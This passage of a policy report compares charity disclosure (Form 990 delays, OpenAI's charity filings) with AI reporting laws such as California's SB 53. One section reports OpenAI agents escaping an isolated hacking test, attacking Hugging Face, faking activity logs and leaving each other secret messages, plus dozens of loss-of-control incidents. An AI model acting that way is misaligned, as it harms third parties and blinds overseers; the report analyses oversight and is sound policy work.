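| 22 September 2026 | American Studio files, using an extension | 20 months |
| 16 November 2026 | The extended deadline passes | 22 months |
| 23 November 2026 | American Studio's return is in the database | 22 months |
| Mid-January 2027 | A return filed on the last day appears, if release again takes two months | 24 months |

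Part of the wait depends on when the charity chooses to file. American Studio filed its 2024 return on 14 May 2025, a day before the deadline, but took four months longer the next year. A donor interested in a single charity can avoid the wait for release by asking the charity for its return, which it must show by law. But rating bodies and researchers who compare thousands of charities need the released data.

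### How long release usually takes

Two months from filing to publication may be faster than usual. Uchida (2026), in *Who funds your nonprofit?*, writes that the IRS takes up to two years to publish returns. Candid, where Uchida works, collects the returns from the IRS and usually ends up with 600,000 to 700,000 for each tax year. By January 2026 it had just under 100,000 for 2025, but charities that use the calendar year did not have to file until May, so the low count is not evidence of a backlog.

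Part of the two years is the time charities take to file. Another Candid researcher, Koob (2021), explained in *Where are the 2019 (and 2020) 990s?* that charities' financial years end in different months and many charities get extensions. IRS processing adds more time, so it could take two years to collect every return for a given year. A researcher who needs the complete set therefore waits much longer than a donor who needs the return of one charity that filed early.

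The wait used to be longer. When GAO, Congress's audit agency, reviewed charity oversight in April 2002, the latest IRS statistics on charities' expenses were for 1998, more than three years earlier. They also lacked data on joint costs, such as the cost of fundraising letters that also educate. GAO had to buy data for 1998 and 1999 from the Urban Institute. The purchased data lacked detailed expenses for some large charities, mainly hospitals, so GAO could report only totals and joint costs for 1999. An ordinary donor therefore had little chance of comparing charities' recent spending.

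### How the returns became data

A computer can read the number in each box of a machine-readable return, but if the return is only an image, someone has to type the numbers in or use software to extract them. For years the IRS received many returns electronically but would not release them in machine-readable form.

Carl Malamud, who runs the open-records group Public.Resource.Org, asked the IRS for the machine-readable returns of nine organisations under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records. The IRS refused, and his group sued. The IRS argued that its own rules on releasing Form 990 applied instead of the Act, but the judge rejected that argument (*Public.Resource.org v. United States Internal Revenue Service*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). The IRS also argued that producing the files would be too much work for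 an overstretched agency. In January 2015 the judge rejected that argument too and gave the IRS 60 days to hand over the files (Venable, 2015).

The ruling covered only nine organisations, but that June the IRS announced it was working on releasing electronic returns generally, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Plans to Begin Releasing Electronic Nonprofit Tax Forms Next Year*. It later posted them in bulk every month to a public storage account run by Amazon.

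Bulk release could cover only the charities that filed electronically, and many still filed on paper. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 made electronic filing compulsory. It also requires the IRS to publish the returns in machine-readable form "as soon as practicable", so the IRS has no fixed deadline for publishing them, although charities have one for filing.

Even published returns can be incomplete. Among foundations and other large funders that had reported giving at least $500,000, Candid found more than 2,000 cases in which the data for fiscal years 2019 to 2024 listed only some of their grants or none. The Aspen Institute's *Comments on U.S. Tax-Exempt Income Tax Return, Form 990 Series* (2025), submitted with Candid and other heavy users of the data, describes returns that list "See attachment" as the only recipient, often with the attachment missing.

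### The backlog of 2020 to 2023

With no deadline to meet, the IRS updated the data more slowly during the pandemic, when it was short of staff. At the end of 2021 it stopped updating the Amazon account and moved the data to its own website, as CPA Practice Advisor (2021) reported. It then accidentally published several hundred thousand confidential forms, took down nearly two years' worth of documents, and posted the confidential forms again a few months later. By late 2022 the IRS had a backlog of nearly half a million unreleased returns, according to ProPublica.

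The Johnson Center, which researches philanthropy, reports that even before 2020, returns took 14 to 18 months to appear after filing. It also cites a September 2022 statement from Candid that the delay for tax year 2019 onwards was well over 36 months for most organisations. Candid can't have been counting from the filing date, because a charity that filed its return for calendar year 2019 in May 2020 had waited only 28 months by September 2022. Candid may have counted from the start of the tax year.

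The loss affected state regulators most directly, because they use the IRS's copies to confirm what charities tell them. A Massachusetts regulator told ProPublica that the missing returns covered the years when charities had spent pandemic relief money. Some charities that had filed on time came under suspicion of not filing. Open990.org, which offered data on executive pay and hospital finances, closed.

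Charity Navigator and Candid let charities submit their returns directly, but only hundreds did, so the voluntary scheme was no substitute for routine release by the IRS. Many of the other charities would presumably have been happy for donors to see their latest accounts but never got around to submitting them.

In 2023 the IRS cleared the backlog by publishing more than 900,000 returns, which ProPublica added to its database.

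### The staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

Between January 2025 and January 2026 the IRS lost 31,273 employees, about 30% of its workforce, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026). The information technology department shrank by 42%, partly because the IRS moved people elsewhere in the agency.

So far these cuts have had no clear effect on the release of Form 990 data. The download page was down for about a month in 2025. The bulk PDF files of returns, which look like the paper form, disappeared in February 2025 and were still missing in September. The Aspen Institute's comments give no cause for either problem. But the IRS lists at least one batch of machine-readable returns for every month from January 2025 to May 2026, and American Studio's return shows that releases continued into the autumn.

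Mandatory electronic filing has probably sped up publication, since nobody has to scan or type up the returns. The IRS still needs staff to fix broken pages and remove confidential forms, but it now has fewer people to do this. The staff cuts seem more likely to cause another long interruption in releases than to delay every release by a few weeks.

### Ten months in England and Wales

Charities in England and Wales have ten months after their financial year ends to report to the Charity Commission. For the 2025 calendar year, the deadline was 31 October 2026, about two weeks before the extended US deadline. The Commission puts the accounts on its public register, usually soon after they arrive.

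The largest charities there must also be audited before they file, and others need a lighter review by an independent examiner if their income is above a threshold, which was £25,000 a year for a long time. More than half of registered charities fall below that figure and need no outside check. A Form 990 needs no outside check whatever the charity's size, so American donors can get a less reliable account of a large charity, after a longer wait.

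The register shows when a charity's accounts are overdue and how late it filed in earlier years. Lateness is itself useful information, because a charity that cannot finish its accounts may have lost control of its money. Persistent failure to file can lead to a formal inquiry, and trustees who have no good excuse for not filing commit an offence.

But a charity can file useless accounts on time. The Commission has periodically checked samples of accounts against a basic standard, which requires a trustees' report, an auditor's or examiner's report if the charity needs one, and a complete and consistent set of accounts. A substantial minority have failed, often because one of these documents was missing, though a computer could record them all as received on time. Small charities have done worse than large ones.

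### Would faster accounts have exposed Kids Company?

Kids Company, a London charity for vulnerable young people, closed on 5 August 2015, days after the British government had given it another £3 million. Its latest published accounts were for 2013, so the latest public balance sheet was 19 months old. Its 2014 accounts were not due until that autumn.

Those old accounts already showed the main warning sign, which was that Kids Company was spending about £23 million a year with almost no reserves and so could not survive a serious interruption in its funding. If it had published its 2014 accounts by May 2015, outsiders would have had newer evidence of the same weakness.

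Readers of the charity's annual reports still couldn't have predicted the date of its collapse, because police began investigating allegations of abuse there only a week before, in July 2015. Donors withdrew, and the charity ran out of money within days. The police later closed the investigation without charges, and in 2021 the High Court found that the charity would probably have survived without the allegations.

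The government was the charity's largest funder, and its senior officials had much more recent figures than the public. They objected in writing to the last grant, but ministers overruled them and the grant went ahead. Publishing the accounts sooner would have made it easier for a small donor to see the risk, but it probably would not have saved the charity or the government's money.

### When an old figure is good enough

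Delay does little harm when the facts change slowly, as a charity's purpose, related organisations and endowment size usually do. It also matters little for long trends. Lecy and Searing's finding that reported overhead fell between 1985 and 2007 would be just as informative if the data for the last year had arrived two years late. Koob argues that old returns are still useful because they cover every funder that has to file, whereas newer data come only from funders that choose to share them.

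An old figure can do harm when readers take it for a current one. Uchida gives the example of a food bank that received a single grant from a grocery chain in 2020. Donors who later see the grant in the food bank's return may assume that the chain still supports it and give elsewhere.

In an emergency, a charity's return almost always comes too late to help donors avoid misuse of their money. A charity that raises money after an earthquake in January 2025 may have spent it all before it files anything, though its return can still help investigators find misuse.

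### Early figures or checked ones

AI developers change their products much faster than most charities change their programs. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its announcements. If it reported on the charity timetable, its figures for safety work done just before the June launch would be due in May 2027, or in November 2027 with an extension. If Anthropic kept releasing a new version every five months, two newer versions would be out by that May and three by that November.

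More frequent reports would help, but figures for short periods are easier to distort. Suppose a developer normally uses 100 million chip-hours a quarter, 5 million of them (5%) for safety research. If it adds a training run of 150 million chip-hours one quarter, the safety share drops to 2%, even though the developer is doing as much safety research as before. It could also move safety experiments into whichever period it had to report. These risks are greater over shorter periods, and Anthropic has published a figure that covers only a single week, two months afterwards.

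Listed companies in the United States have long published unaudited quarterly figures followed by an audited annual report. AI developers could do the same, and the early figures would be more trustworthy if each developer also had to publish any difference the auditor found. If a developer reported 5% every quarter and then had to correct the year's figure to 3%, readers would be less likely to trust its next quarterly report. The correction would still come too late for anyone who had relied on the 5%, so urgent dangers need a separate and much faster report. AI laws that require developers to report serious incidents set deadlines measured in days.

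## What OpenAI's charity filings showed and left out

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity, so its Form 990s show how well charity disclosure works for an AI developer. The returns for its first three years gave outsiders an unusually detailed view of a leading AI laboratory. In 2019 OpenAI moved most of its work into a company the charity controlled, and the later returns cover little more than the charity's own grants and bank balance.

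### Gifts, pay and computing before 2019

When OpenAI launched, it said backers including Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and Amazon Web Services had committed $1 billion. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the charity's returns, lists gifts of $130.5 million from 2016 to 2019, or 13% of that sum. This doesn't necessarily mean anyone broke a promise, because OpenAI had said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in its first few years. But the pledge was a very poor guide to OpenAI's budget, and the returns were the best public evidence of that.

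The returns do not show which backers gave money, because charities can withhold donors' names. In 2024, after Musk sued it, OpenAI said he had given less than $45 million.

OpenAI's revenue for 2018 was $50 million on its tax return but $30 million in its financial statements. The difference was a $20 million donation that was pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018. OpenAI's *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ* explains that the charity counted the money in 2018 on its tax return and in 2017 in its financial statements.

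The filings revealed more about pay. In 2016 the charity paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, $1.9 million and the researcher Ian Goodfellow $808,243. In 2017 Sutskever received $748,908, and five other researchers and engineers received more than $400,000 each. Few AI companies published comparable details about pay.

The 2017 return also listed $7.9 million for cloud computing, about 28% of the charity's expenses. Form 990 has no row for computing, but charities must name their largest expenses that fit no other row. In Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a copy of the 2018 return, the expenses listed by type add up to $20.7 million of the $51.5 million total. Cloud computing was probably most of the other $30.8 million, so spending on it probably grew quickly after 2017. Neither return divided computing between safety and capabilities work.

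### The charity after 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which the charity controlled through another company. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the partnership that July. The charity signed its return for 2018, the last detailed account of the laboratory, on 15 November 2019, eight months after OpenAI created the partnership.

| Year | Gifts received | Total revenue | Expenses |
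|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $50.0 million | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $31.9 million | $3.3 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $3.5 million | $13.0 million |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $11,728 | $1.4 million |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $44,485 | $1.3 million |
| 2023 | $5.0 million | $5.4 million | $2.9 million |
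| 2024 | $4,433 | $691,271 | $7.8 million |

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the business's 2024 revenue was about $3.7 billion, more than 5,000 times the charity's. It estimates the business's spending at well over $4 billion, which would make the charity's expenses less than 0.2% of that. The business did not have to publish its accounts, so these estimates rely partly on documents journalists had seen, which included projections for the last quarter of the year.

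The charity's expenses may have fallen less in 2019 than its return shows. The return lists ordinary staff wages as minus $1.26 million, although its pay list names five engineers and researchers who received about $892,000 from the charity. Most likely, the new partnership repaid the charity for staff costs, and the charity subtracted the repayments from its wage bill. If so, the expense total understates what the charity first paid out, much as it does when a charity nets out a telemarketer's fee.

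### Why the business is missing from the form

Each legal entity files its own Form 990, even if it controls a much larger entity. A charity that owns part of a partnership normally adds its share of the partnership's income to its own figures, but OpenAI's partnerships allocated the charity no income or loss in 2024. OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* explains that investors and employees were entitled to profits up to a cap, and the charity to whatever remained.

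The filings also left out the charity's most valuable asset, its stake in OpenAI's business. The charity reported assets of $14.7 million at the end of 2024, almost all of it cash. Ten months later OpenAI valued the stake at $130 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The stake had become much more valuable because OpenAI had changed the stake's terms, but a reader of the balance sheet would not have guessed that the charity owned such a stake at all.

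Schedule R, which lists related organisations, adds little. For 2024 it names 12 related companies and describes the business of each as "Research and Technology". The columns for income, assets and percentage owned are blank. Filling in the first two would have shown only the charity's share of each company's income and assets, which might have been zero.

The 2021 schedule, OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), named only two related companies but gave more figures. It listed $3.6 million for facilities and other assets that the charity shared with OpenAI LP, $211,009 for shared staff, and $228,827 for repayments from the partnership. In 2024 the charity again reported sharing facilities and receiving repayments but gave no amounts. The form does not require amounts for every such transaction, so the charity may have followed the rules.

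Readers can use the list of names to look up the accounts of OpenAI's British and Irish subsidiaries, because both countries make companies file accounts on public registers. Those accounts cover only the subsidiaries, though, and Delaware, where OpenAI's main companies have been registered, doesn't require companies to file public accounts.

Under the charity's achievements, the written part of the 2024 return lists the video model Sora, free access to the model o1-mini, and a new method for training models to follow safety rules. But the charity had one employee that year, and its expenses do not include the cost of this work.

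### An almost perfect program ratio

Programs made up 89% of the charity's spending in 2018, when it ran a laboratory, and 98.7% in 2024, when it mostly gave grants. It reported no fundraising costs in either year. That is questionable for 2018 because it received $49.9 million in gifts that year, although a few founders can raise a lot from rich acquaintances without spending much.

Allen and colleagues (2024) found that charities receiving financial support from related organisations were more likely than others to report zero or understated fundraising costs, and also more likely to report no administrative costs.

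Related companies can pay a charity's administrative costs, as they did for OpenAI's board. According to the 2024 return, the eight directors other than the chief executive, Sam Altman, each worked about five hours a week for the charity and none for related companies. Yet the related companies paid them a total of $971,226.

| Who pays the eight directors | Programs | Management | Program ratio |
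|---|---|---|---|
| Related companies, as reported | $7.67 million | $0.10 million | 98.7% |
| The charity | $7.67 million | $1.07 million | 87.7% |

The first row is defensible, because much of the board's work was presumably overseeing the business. The payments appear in the return's pay list, so a careful reader can do this calculation, but someone who looks only at the ratio would miss the payments.

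The pay list had also become less informative. Three of the people on it were in a scheme that gave them a share of a related company's future profits. Under tax rules for such schemes, the return values those shares at $0 when the company granted them, though they may eventually be worth far more than the salaries listed beside them.

The same problem would affect any estimate of what share of OpenAI's spending goes to safety. In 2024 the charity gave $7.6 million in grants, about $6.3 million (82%) of it for AI safety. Most of the safety money supported university research under OpenAI's "superalignment" program on controlling very capable AI. The company had separately pledged 20% of its compute to that program. The safety grants made up about 80% of the charity's expenses but less than 0.2% of what the charity and the business spent together. Neither figure is the share for OpenAI as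 a whole, because the business also did safety research and the return does not show what that cost.

A reporting rule for AI developers therefore has to specify which companies in a group a figure covers. Otherwise a developer could put its safety team in a small subsidiary and report only that subsidiary's spending.

### How the mission statement changed

Form 990 asks each charity to describe its mission briefly on the first page. OpenAI has rewritten its answer several times.

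| Document | How it described the mission |
|---|---|
| Early registration papers | To help the world build "safe AI technology" and "openly share its plans and capabilities" |
| Returns for 2018 and 2020 | To help build "safe AI technology"; the 2018 text no longer promised to share plans |
| Returns for 2022 and 2023 | To build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
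| Return for 2024 | To ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" |

The first row comes from papers OpenAI prepared when it registered as a charity, and the Indian news site BOOM quotes the wording for 2022. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noted that the 2024 return dropped "safely" and that this coincided with OpenAI's restructuring. Fortune (2026) reported that every earlier filing had included the word. That is slightly wrong, because the 2018 return said "safe AI technology", not "safely".

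The change shows that OpenAI described itself differently to the IRS, but not that it did less safety work. Elsewhere in the 2024 return, the charity still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity", and most of its grants went to safety research. Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025, less than three weeks after the restructuring, so the new text probably reflects the new structure rather than anything that happened in 2024. The new wording is also almost the same as a sentence in OpenAI's 2018 charter, a public statement of its principles.

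The return also dropped "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". This deletion is more informative than the removal of "safely" because it matches a change that outsiders can confirm, since the restructuring made it easier for investors to profit. A mission statement is most useful as a prompt to look for such changes. Because the statement is easy to rewrite, neither removing "safely" nor restoring it would prove much.

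### The dispute over governing documents

A charity's bylaws set out who can appoint and remove its directors. Those rules mattered at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days. Federal law requires charities to show the public their returns and their original application for tax exemption, but not their current bylaws. On Form 990, a charity only has to state whether and how it makes its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available to the public.

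In its returns for 2018 and 2021, OpenAI answered "Documents available upon request." Wired requested them after Altman's dismissal and reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had refused to provide its governing documents. OpenAI told Wired that it had stopped distributing additional internal documents in 2022. In its return for 2024, OpenAI says no documents are available "except as required by law".

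Wired called this the end of a promise. OpenAI could reply that the form covers what a charity did during the tax year and does not bind it afterwards. Either way, readers had relied on a voluntary practice that OpenAI could end without notice, and OpenAI ended it just before the documents became most useful.

The 2024 return has a similar gap. The charity reported significant changes to its governing documents, but the only one it described was its change of name to OpenAI Foundation on 28 October 2025, the day it completed the restructuring.

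Charity Navigator gives OpenAI's charity 100% for having financial statements and a policy on keeping records, but 0% for tax form disclosure. An accountant compiled or reviewed the charity's 2024 financial statements but did not audit them. California requires charities registered there to get an audit and make it public only if their yearly revenue is at least $2 million, and the charity's revenue was below that in 2024.

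The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a much smaller nonprofit in Berkeley that studies risks from advanced AI, posts its returns on its website. California's audit rule also applies to it in years when its revenue is high enough. It does not control a large business, so its documents cover nearly all of its work. They would be less informative if it moved its researchers into a company, even if it kept publishing every page.

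### What the foundation and the company must publish now

Since a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and a company, OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation's board still controls the company. The foundation's wealth is mostly on paper, as a stake in the company that was 26% at the restructuring, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of critics, asked the newspaper whether the foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

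The foundation must still file a yearly return. Its 2025 return, the first to cover the restructuring, was due by 16 November 2026 with an extension. Future returns should contain more information about grants, because the foundation now has far more to give. California's rule will also require an audit if the foundation's revenue reaches $2 million. The foundation owns only a minority of the company's shares, so whether the audited statements would include the company's figures depends on how accountants interpret its control over the company.

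The company is a public benefit corporation, which means that its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. Delaware law requires such a company to report to its shareholders at least once every two years. The report has to cover:

- the goals that the board has set for the public benefit;
- the standards it uses to measure progress;
- facts about how well the company has met those standards;
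- the board's assessment of its success.

The company chooses the standards itself. It does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it, though it can commit to both in its governing documents. As a shareholder, the foundation will receive the report, but the public may never see it. The law also does not require the company to publish its accounts or what it pays its researchers, so the public is entitled to less information about OpenAI's main business now than in 2018.

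A stock market listing would change some of that. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI announced a confidential filing for one in June 2026, and values the company at $852 billion. Before selling shares, OpenAI would have to make the filing public, including audited accounts for the whole group. After that it would publish quarterly figures and the pay of its top executives. Investors would learn its total research spending, but US securities law doesn't require a separate figure for safety research.

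## What AI reporting laws require, and what stays confidential

AI laws in California, New York and the European Union (EU) require developers to report serious incidents and describe how they manage dangers. None requires them to disclose how much they spend on safety, how many people they employ for that work, or how they divide their compute between safety and capabilities.

### Three sets of rules

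California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The fullest duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, the risk that a model helps kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

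New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the amended text.

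The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply.

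| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Public documents | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The same | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed to manage risk |
| Documents for the regulator | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus a statement of who owns the developer | Full safety framework and a risk report on each model |
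| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
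| Figures on safety spending, safety staff or the division of compute | None | None | None |

For a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and about $1 million for one violation in California.

The American deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days start when an incident is discovered. New York's 72 hours start when the developer concludes that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe one has, so the developer gains no time by delaying its conclusion.

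### What the documents contain

A safety framework explains how a developer tests its models for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The developer writes its own framework, and both American laws let the attorney general seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. That is stricter than Form 990, because a charity that reports having a conflict-of-interest policy faces no tax penalty merely for breaking it. The possible penalty also gives developers a reason to promise little. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

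When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A smaller developer has to publish little more than its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

The EU comes closest to asking developers about resources. A developer must record how much compute it used to train each model and give the AI Office that figure on request. The figure is a total for the model, so it does not show how much went to safety. Under the code, a signatory's management must also oversee the allocation of staff, money and compute to the people responsible for systemic risks, but the code does not set an amount or a standard way to measure what is allocated.

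New York might be able to require such figures without a new law, because RAISE lets its office consider extra reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. SB 53 gives California's agencies no similar power.

A developer that volunteers a figure takes some legal risk. Both American laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that falsely claimed to use a fifth of its compute for safety could break that rule. But no law defines safety compute, so a developer could often defend a generous count as reasonable.

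### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

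SB 53 recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

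Nobody reported deaths, injuries or damage on the scale of a catastrophe, so only the fourth kind could plausibly apply. Outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and left each other secret messages, which looks like deception. The agents were taking a hacking test, which isn't necessarily designed to provoke deception of the developer. The state's conclusion is therefore easier to defend if the attack did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether it did, when deciding whether to report.

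The EU code might have covered the attack, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately and gives developers five days to report them. But the AI Act applies to models on the European market, so it may not have covered some of the models in OpenAI's tests, which were experimental.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. The public knows about most of them because developers chose to disclose them or let in outside investigators, who accepted limits on what they could examine.

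### Enforcement in the first year

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek penalties under the law. In September 2026 he served a subpoena on OpenAI while monitoring the industry's compliance with state laws more broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI under California's public-nuisance provisions and its Unfair Competition Law, which covers all kinds of business. He is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the surrender of profits, and court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

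Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public heard about no more than a third of them. OpenAI may argue that the figures count different kinds of event. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

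Two days after the suit, the state government proposed stricter rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing, and more openness about the use of AI to develop new models. It also recommends that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown. Most of these recommendations would need new legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

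An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a review by Ziosi and twelve co-authors. It explains that SB 53 trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state commissioned.

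Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step. They argue that a law that produces evidence is valuable in itself, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed. They also conclude that California must get enough information about serious incidents and build a stronger system for evaluating models. One author has since joined Anthropic, and another the Office of Emergency Services.

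AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares these laws with a similar one in Illinois, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the law producing evidence. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and outside investigators produced the evidence, none of which SB 53 required.

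### Thresholds

A reporting threshold gives organisations near it a reason to stay below it. The economist Benjamin Marx found that US charities cluster just below the receipts threshold for filing the full Form 990 instead of the shorter version. Travis St. Clair, a public policy researcher, found a similar cluster in New York just below the revenue at which the state required an independent audit. Some charities may have turned down or postponed income, and others may have left it out of their reports.

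Researchers can detect a cluster among thousands of charities, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If one of them trained a model with just under 10^26 operations to avoid reporting, researchers could not detect it from a statistical pattern.

AI models can also fall below the threshold without anyone trying to avoid it, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations.

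Whether SB 53 covers those models depends on what Kaplan counted. The law adds the computation used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold for a frontier model. If the developer then updates the model with another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model, even though no single stage exceeded the threshold.

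If Kaplan's totals include all of those stages, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would then have had no duty to publish risk reports on them or to tell the state about their critical safety incidents. The law only encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, but a company can end a voluntary practice, as OpenAI did when it stopped providing its governing documents on request.

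Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained or begun training one model above the threshold, whether or not it released that model. The law would then protect employees in safety roles who report catastrophic dangers from any of its general-purpose models, including those below the threshold.

SB 53 is less clear about training data that another model wrote. A developer might use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a large model that it never releases, and use that model's output to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^25 operations. The law does not specify whether the compute used to write the data counts towards the smaller model's total. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes it, though the smaller model would exceed the EU's threshold even without it.

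Outsiders can't easily tell which models are covered. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, considering whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

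SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward its threshold, so a developer could not avoid the law's fullest duties by putting its research in a small subsidiary.

### Reports that only a regulator sees

SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and whistleblowers' reports from California's public-records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly report on incidents, but the report can include only combined figures that do not identify developers.

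There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a model got past its controls could help someone repeat the attack, and a developer may be more candid when its competitors can't read the report. But a confidential report is useful only if the regulator keeps it safe and uses it, and California failed to do either with charities' donor lists.

#### Donor lists

For years California required charities that raised money there to give the attorney general their Schedule B, the part of Form 990 that names large donors. The state promised to keep the lists confidential. Two conservative charities, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation and the Thomas More Law Center, refused to hand theirs over and sued. During the case, the foundation found nearly 2,000 confidential lists that the state had posted on its website by mistake. An expert witness also discovered he could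 open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents on the site by changing one digit in a web address.

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that preventing charity fraud was an important aim, but the state had collected lists from tens of thousands of charities each year and hardly ever used them to start an investigation. It could have asked for a charity's list once it had grounds for suspicion. The Court required the state to show that its demand was narrowly tailored, because disclosure might discourage people from supporting unpopular causes, and found that the state had not done so.

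Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Court should not have struck down the rule for every charity, because most donors had no reason to fear reprisals. The IRS still collects these donor lists from charities.

The ruling protects freedom of association, so it does not directly threaten AI incident reports, which don't identify a group's supporters. SB 53 also requires reports from a few companies rather than tens of thousands of charities. Still, a state would find it harder to justify collecting confidential AI reports if it never used them.

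#### Serious incidents at British charities

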